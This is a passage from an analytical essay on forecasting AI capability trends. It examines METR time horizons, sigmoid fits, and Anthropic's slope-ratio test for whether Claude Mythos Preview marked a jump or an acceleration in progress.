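The scale may also have created part of the bend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

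Frontier models crossed this easy stretch at about the time of the supposed bend. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, puts GPT-4 (March 2023) at 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) at 60 minutes. Some of the fast growth in between may therefore reflect how human time converts into difficulty. This conversion can't explain the whole speed-up, because time horizons kept growing quickly after they passed 30 minutes. If anything, correcting for it would make progress before the 30-minute mark look slower and so move the bend later.

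### A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that progress might already be slowing. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and ends at a ceiling, to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models:

time horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂),

where σ is the logistic function, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the date of the inflection. Growth is fastest at the inflection and slows after it. METR had reported that a sigmoid would put this point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues got 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint.

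A major reason to distrust this date is that the sigmoid minimises squared errors in the time horizon itself, while METR's exponential minimises squared errors in its logarithm. Suppose a curve predicts a horizon of 4 minutes for a model measured at 2 minutes, and 140 minutes for a model measured at 160. In raw minutes, the second squared error is 100 times the first, whereas in logarithms the first is about 27 times the second. The sigmoid's three parameters therefore depend mostly on the five models from 2025.

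Whether progress counts as slowing also depends on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes the straight line of the capability index and the exponential rise of time horizons as essentially the same picture. If time horizons instead rose by a fixed number of hours each year, each doubling would take longer than the last, which would be a sharp slowdown when measured in doublings.

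The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. If these errors are in squared minutes, as their size suggests, the typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes. METR did not fit its curve to minimise this kind of error, so the curve was bound to do worse by this measure. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves on the data they had fitted them to.

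Their main argument also rests on the proposal that capability is the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, each of which follows a sigmoid. When one levels off, the other can keep capability growing for a while. They estimated inflection points of 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, and concluded that progress would soon plateau without another breakthrough.

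They also proved that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially before its first inflection and levels off after its last. In that simplified version, growth in the logarithm of capability can only slow down, so the model could not produce the acceleration that Epoch AI found. The fitted version can, because it switches the reasoning component on only for reasoning models.

### What later models scored

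A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection. GPT-5 was released two months after the estimated inflection, and METR originally estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The fitted curve must have passed close to that, so its ceiling was probably no more than about five hours. METR's new task suite raised GPT-5's estimate to 3 hours 34 minutes, so the equivalent ceiling on the new scale would be about eight hours.

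METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview followed at 16 hours or more. The simple sigmoid had failed within weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists it first among slowdowns that forecasters announced too early, before official projections for solar power and birth rates.

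The two-technology model needs a separate test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. Extending GPT-5's original estimate at METR's old rate, one doubling every seven months, gives about 7 hours for July. The reasoning component can at most double after its inflection, so if base models had levelled off by that month, the ceiling would be about 14 hours, or 21 on the new scale. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take people about a working week. That is well above this rough ceiling, although METR measured the model with yet another set of tasks.

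Ge and colleagues had said that they weren't trying to establish a rigorous forecast, only to show that exponential forecasts were fragile. Their later ICML paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a more confident title but makes the same case, and also calls for better ways to evaluate forecasts. Searches found no reply from them to the later scores.

### How little a few points can show about curvature

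The data can't rule out a plateau. METR doesn't fit sigmoids because, when only the left side of the curve is visible, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. In the next table, the time horizon doubles every four months at first, and all values are multiples of where a pure exponential would be today.

| Ceiling | Shortfall from the exponential today | Value after one year | Value after two years |
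|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8 | 64 |
| 32 | 3% | 6.4 | 21 |
| 8 | 11% | 4.0 | 7.1 |

Nobody could detect a 3% shortfall in current estimates, and even an 11% shortfall would be hard to detect, yet the forecasts differ by a factor of nine after two years. The failure of one sigmoid with a low ceiling is therefore little evidence against a sigmoid with a higher ceiling.

The same problem affects claims of acceleration. If frontier models appear every three months with a scatter of 1.2 index points, a parabola fitted to two years of scores gives a 95% interval of about ±5.8 points a year for the annual change in pace. A steady pace of 16 points a year could easily seem to be rising or falling by a third every year. Three years of scores narrow the interval to ±2.1, and four years to ±1.0. But a longer series is also more likely to include a change like the arrival of reasoning models, which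 a parabola describes badly.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who have no model of what drives progress should, by default, expect a trend to last about as long again as it has already lasted. If the trend is seven years old, the chance that it ends within the next two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. This forecast depends on when the trend last changed shape, which is uncertain. If that was in spring 2024, the trend was about two and a half years old in late 2026, and the chance rises to 44%.

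### Where the two series stood in late 2026

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR added this warning in May 2026, when it published its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. The suite has 31 tasks that METR estimates would take people at least eight hours, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. Above 16 hours, the best models fail too few of the suite's tasks for METR to locate the 50% point.

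Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the series on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal puts the new doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. The longer tasks extend the range, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the update's full title.

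A doubling time of 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year, the rate *METR Time Horizons* calculated from the January figures. That analysis forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computation. The November update shows no slowdown yet.

A new task suite can create a false jump, like any other change in test settings. The move to Time Horizon 1.1 raised GPT-5's estimate by 56% although the model was the same. At the current pace, a real increase of that size would take more than two months. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite, and a filter should use only those scores.

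The slope of METR's series is more trustworthy than its individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Including failed human attempts raised individual horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies all horizons equally doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would, for example if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that.

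Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts the rise in OpenAI's internal version at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. This is weak evidence of a further speed-up, because the two versions may not track the same models and, with an error of 1.2 points in each score, a rate calculated from two models fourteen months apart has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points a year.

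Progress on benchmarks also differs from progress on ordinary work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% time horizon of around three hours or less, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. However, OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give agents as the agents improved. If they now assign harder ones, the success rate understates progress.

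The question of a jump or a steeper trend has come up again at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's assessment that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that the public models alone could support a case for a single step at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. The unreleased models that METR could include make the steeper slope much more convincing. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

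## Claude Mythos Preview: one model above the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests and risks, introduced a test for whether Anthropic's progress was accelerating. The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling of the company's pace of progress. Anthropic used to rule this out by showing that its models failed certain research tasks, but recent models pass nearly all of them, so it began to measure the pace directly.

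### The slope-ratio test

The test uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Only a few benchmarks and models link the internal scores to the public ones, so values on the two indexes aren't comparable.

For each Claude model, Anthropic takes the highest score across thinking and effort settings, then drops every model that did not beat its predecessors. As in Ho and colleagues' test, it fits one straight line up to a breakpoint and another from there on. However, Anthropic picks the breakpoint itself from the remaining models. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

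Anthropic used each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn as the breakpoint, and the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but that later slope is fitted to two models over two months.

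### How one high score moves the ratio

Suppose a company releases a frontier model every three months, and each gains 3 index points on the last. Its ninth model then gains an extra 6 points, and its tenth gains the usual 3 again. A second company doubles its pace after its seventh model, so its ninth is also 6 points above the old line. With no noise in the scores, the slope ratios are:

| Breakpoint | Jump: after model 9 | Jump: after model 10 | Slope change: after model 9 | Slope change: after model 10 |
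|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Model 7 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Model 8 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Model 9 | – | 0.9 | – | 1.7 |

For the jump, the ratio rises as the breakpoint approaches the last model. If the later segment has n evenly spaced models, a jump of J points at the last one adds 6J/(n(n + 1)) points per release to the segment's slope. This equals J when n is 2 and J/5 when n is 5. For the slope change, the ratio stays near 2 wherever the breakpoint is.

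Anthropic's ratios more than double as the breakpoint moves. This fits either a sudden jump at Mythos Preview or a slope change that began with it, and one model isn't enough to distinguish the two. A slope change that began several models earlier fits less well, because adding Opus 4.6 to the earlier segment hardly altered its slope.

The highest ratio also depends on the release schedule. If the first company's ninth model had come two months after its eighth instead of three, and still landed 6 points above the line, the ratio at model 8 would have been 4. With a six-month gap, it would have been 2.

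### How uncertain the score was

Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. In a later system card, it put Mythos Preview's best score at 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. That implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. An error of that size in the last score would change a slope measured over two months by about 10 points a year, or roughly two thirds of the old pace.

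The true uncertainty is probably about twice as large, because the random selections overlap, as they did for the breakpoint dates in METR's series. However, an unrepresentative set of benchmarks may shift neighbouring Claude models in the same direction, and that part of the error would cancel out of the slope.

Anthropic also points out that most of its benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview. On easy benchmarks, a couple of percentage points can make a large difference to the index. If a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 in the index formula, going from 50% to 52% corresponds to 0.8 index points, but going from 95% to 97% corresponds to 5.3.

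Anthropic tested the ratio by leaving out families of benchmarks and groups of models. It describes the ratio as relatively stable under these changes, but concludes elsewhere in the same document that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. Both can be true if the bend was upward in every version but differed in size. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

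Anthropic also refit the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then. The newest model is always at the end of the trend line, where it has the most influence on the slope. If every earlier Claude model had also looked like a break in the trend when it was new, the break at Mythos Preview would mean little. This is the right check, but Anthropic doesn't give the ratios for the earlier models, so readers can't judge how unusual Mythos Preview was.

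### Opus 4.7 on the old line

Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and conceded that it was the weaker model. A passage quoted from the Opus 4.7 system card gives Opus 4.7's place on the trend. Anthropic fitted a line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, which rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, within the usual scatter.

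The slope ratio excludes Opus 4.7 because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. The ratio describes the best model a company can build, which doesn't change when the company releases a weaker one.

But under this rule, models near the old line can't bring the ratio back down after one unusually high score, even if that score was partly luck. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the 13.6-point line, the distances above give a ratio of about 3.6 with the breakpoint there. If Opus 4.7 counted too, the ratio would be 2.2.

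### A jump, a slope change or separate tiers

If there was a one-time jump, later frontier models should stay about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview, but if the slope changed, the gap should keep growing.

A third explanation is that Mythos Preview belongs to a separate tier of larger models. Anthropic itself groups its models into classes, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares that model with "more capable Opus- or Mythos-class models". In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi cites Opus 4.7's place on the trend line as support for this view and attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size. If so, the Opus models should stay on the old line, while the Mythos models follow a parallel line above it.

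The next system cards provide some evidence, but small differences between rows mean little because Anthropic refits the index for each card and the scores for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 come from only 11 evaluations. Mythos Preview scored 158.3 on those same 11.

| Model | Index score (95% interval) | In the slope ratio | Position relative to the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 (156.2–162.8) | Yes | 5.8 points above |
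| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | No | 1.0 point above |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | No | On it |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | Yes | About as far above as Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | No | Above, like the Mythos models |

Opus 4.8 fits the tier explanation. Anthropic found that it scored between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, so it left the ratios unchanged.

Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was the first test of the slope because it was the next model to advance the frontier. It came nine weeks after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher. That is a rate of 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old pace. Anthropic describes this as the old trend line shifted up by one jump and considers it inconsistent with compounding acceleration. With the breakpoint at Mythos Preview, the slope ratio would be close to 1, as in the bottom row of the constructed jump. In its discussion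 of Mythos 5, Anthropic compares the model with the line through the frontier before Mythos Preview and doesn't give a new ratio.

Anthropic's data don't fully support its conclusion. If the pace had doubled, Mythos 5 should have gained 4.7 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the error bars imply a standard deviation of about 2.7 points for the difference between the scores. On that assumption, a gain of 2.4 points is only about 1.5 times as likely under the old pace as under a doubled one. Errors shared by the two models would make the comparison more precise, but the close match with the old pace must be partly luck.

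Some evidence from outside the index supports this. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, although it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Results follow a similar pattern on an Anthropic research task that measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Opus 4.6 achieved a 31-fold speed-up, Mythos Preview 61-fold and Mythos 5 70-fold.

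Those figures come from a re-run in June, after Anthropic found that its test machines had been using different processors. The correction raised Mythos Preview's result by 43% and Opus 4.6's by 2%. On this task, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 grew from 1.4 times to 2 times, although neither model had changed.

Opus 5's score then counted against the tier explanation. At 13.6 points a year, the old trend would have reached about 157 by late July, and Opus 5 scored about 5 points higher. Anthropic notes that it was the first Opus model above the trend. Anthropic does not interpret the result as a further change of slope, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

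Size alone therefore can't explain the gap, unless Opus 5 is much larger than earlier Opus models. Some of the improvement more plausibly came from training methods that Anthropic first used in Mythos Preview and later applied to Opus. That would also fit the company's claim that specific research advances produced the original gain.

Anthropic excluded Opus 5 from the ratio, even though its score was nominally the highest so far, on the grounds that it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. But the intervals of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview also overlap heavily, and Anthropic counted Mythos 5 as a new frontier model. The same rule should apply to both. Excluding Opus 5 didn't hide an acceleration, because it scored only 0.8 points higher than Mythos 5 after about six weeks, half the gain expected at the old pace, and including it would have lowered the ratio.

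Two more large models followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes it as advancing the frontier in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. If its index score was also a record, it belongs in the slope ratio. Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, would count only if it scored higher than that, and it is unclear from the treatment of Opus 5 how large the margin would have to be.

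### Whether AI research caused the bend

The slope ratio can't identify what caused a change in pace. Anthropic uses it mainly to rule out AI doubling the pace of progress, which can hardly be happening if the pace hasn't increased. Once the test showed a bend, the company had to justify not counting it as a sign of automated research, and gave four reasons.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify, who said they had made the advances without significant help from AI. This would settle much of the question if outsiders could verify it, but Anthropic withholds the details as commercially sensitive research and has shared more only with external reviewers.

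Another reason is that the measurement is retrospective. If AI did speed up the work on Mythos Preview, it was the models Anthropic had at the time that did so. Any contribution Mythos Preview itself makes to research can appear only in the scores of its successors. This point is valid, but it is not reassuring about Mythos Preview, because it means the test detects AI-driven acceleration at least one model generation late.

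Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, about three and a half months before the release of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is therefore the first frontier model that could show the effect, and its score shows no sign of it. This is a weak test, though, because much of the work on Mythos 5 may have been finished before Mythos Preview could help.

Anthropic also argues that making researchers more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because new ideas also need computing power. In a staff survey, the average estimate was that Mythos Preview made people about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculates that this speeds up overall progress less than twofold, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity uplift roughly ten times as large.

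If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply that fourfold productivity makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt has estimated about 1.75 times for the same uplift. Both are below the threshold of 2, but on Greenblatt's estimate, productivity would only have to rise from 4 to about 5.6 times to reach it, far less than the survey figures imply. The survey can't settle the difference because it was an informal, voluntary poll, and people are not very good at estimating their own productivity.

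Some staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions during the first weeks of use. Anthropic followed up on these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and that the model had sometimes carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledges that it investigated only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

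An outside reader might not find any of this decisive, because the size of the gain is itself a reason for concern. An analyst who made this case noted that Anthropic had gained about 8 index points in two months, which used to take half a year or more. If that pace continued, METR's time horizons might double every month, and AI systems could complete tasks of more than 11,000 working hours by the end of 2026. The analyst thought this unlikely and suspected that Mythos Preview was an outlier.

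The extrapolation has not held up. On the same schedule, the best models would have reached about 700 hours by early September, but GPT-6 Astra reportedly manages about a working week. Part of the argument still holds, because even a one-time jump in capability could cause a lasting increase in the pace of progress if the better model is more useful for research.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can use public benchmark scores to repeat the slope-ratio calculation and to compare Claude models. They can also check whether Anthropic applies its rules consistently from one system card to the next. They can't reproduce Anthropic's index values, because most of the benchmarks are internal, and they have to trust the company about the ablations, the refits at past dates and the interviews with researchers.

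METR has seen more than the public has. Its October assessment gives a ratio of 1.9, almost the same as the 1.86 that Anthropic got in April with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, but METR's ratio is based on more than one high score.

Even so, a ratio of this size doesn't exclude a jump. If progress continued at 13.6 points a year from October 2025 to October 2026, with a single jump of 5.8 points in April, a straight line through evenly spaced scores from that year would be about 1.6 times as steep as the old one, which is within METR's interval. Distinguishing a jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress requires knowing whether scores kept rising further above the old line after April, and the models that could show this are not public.
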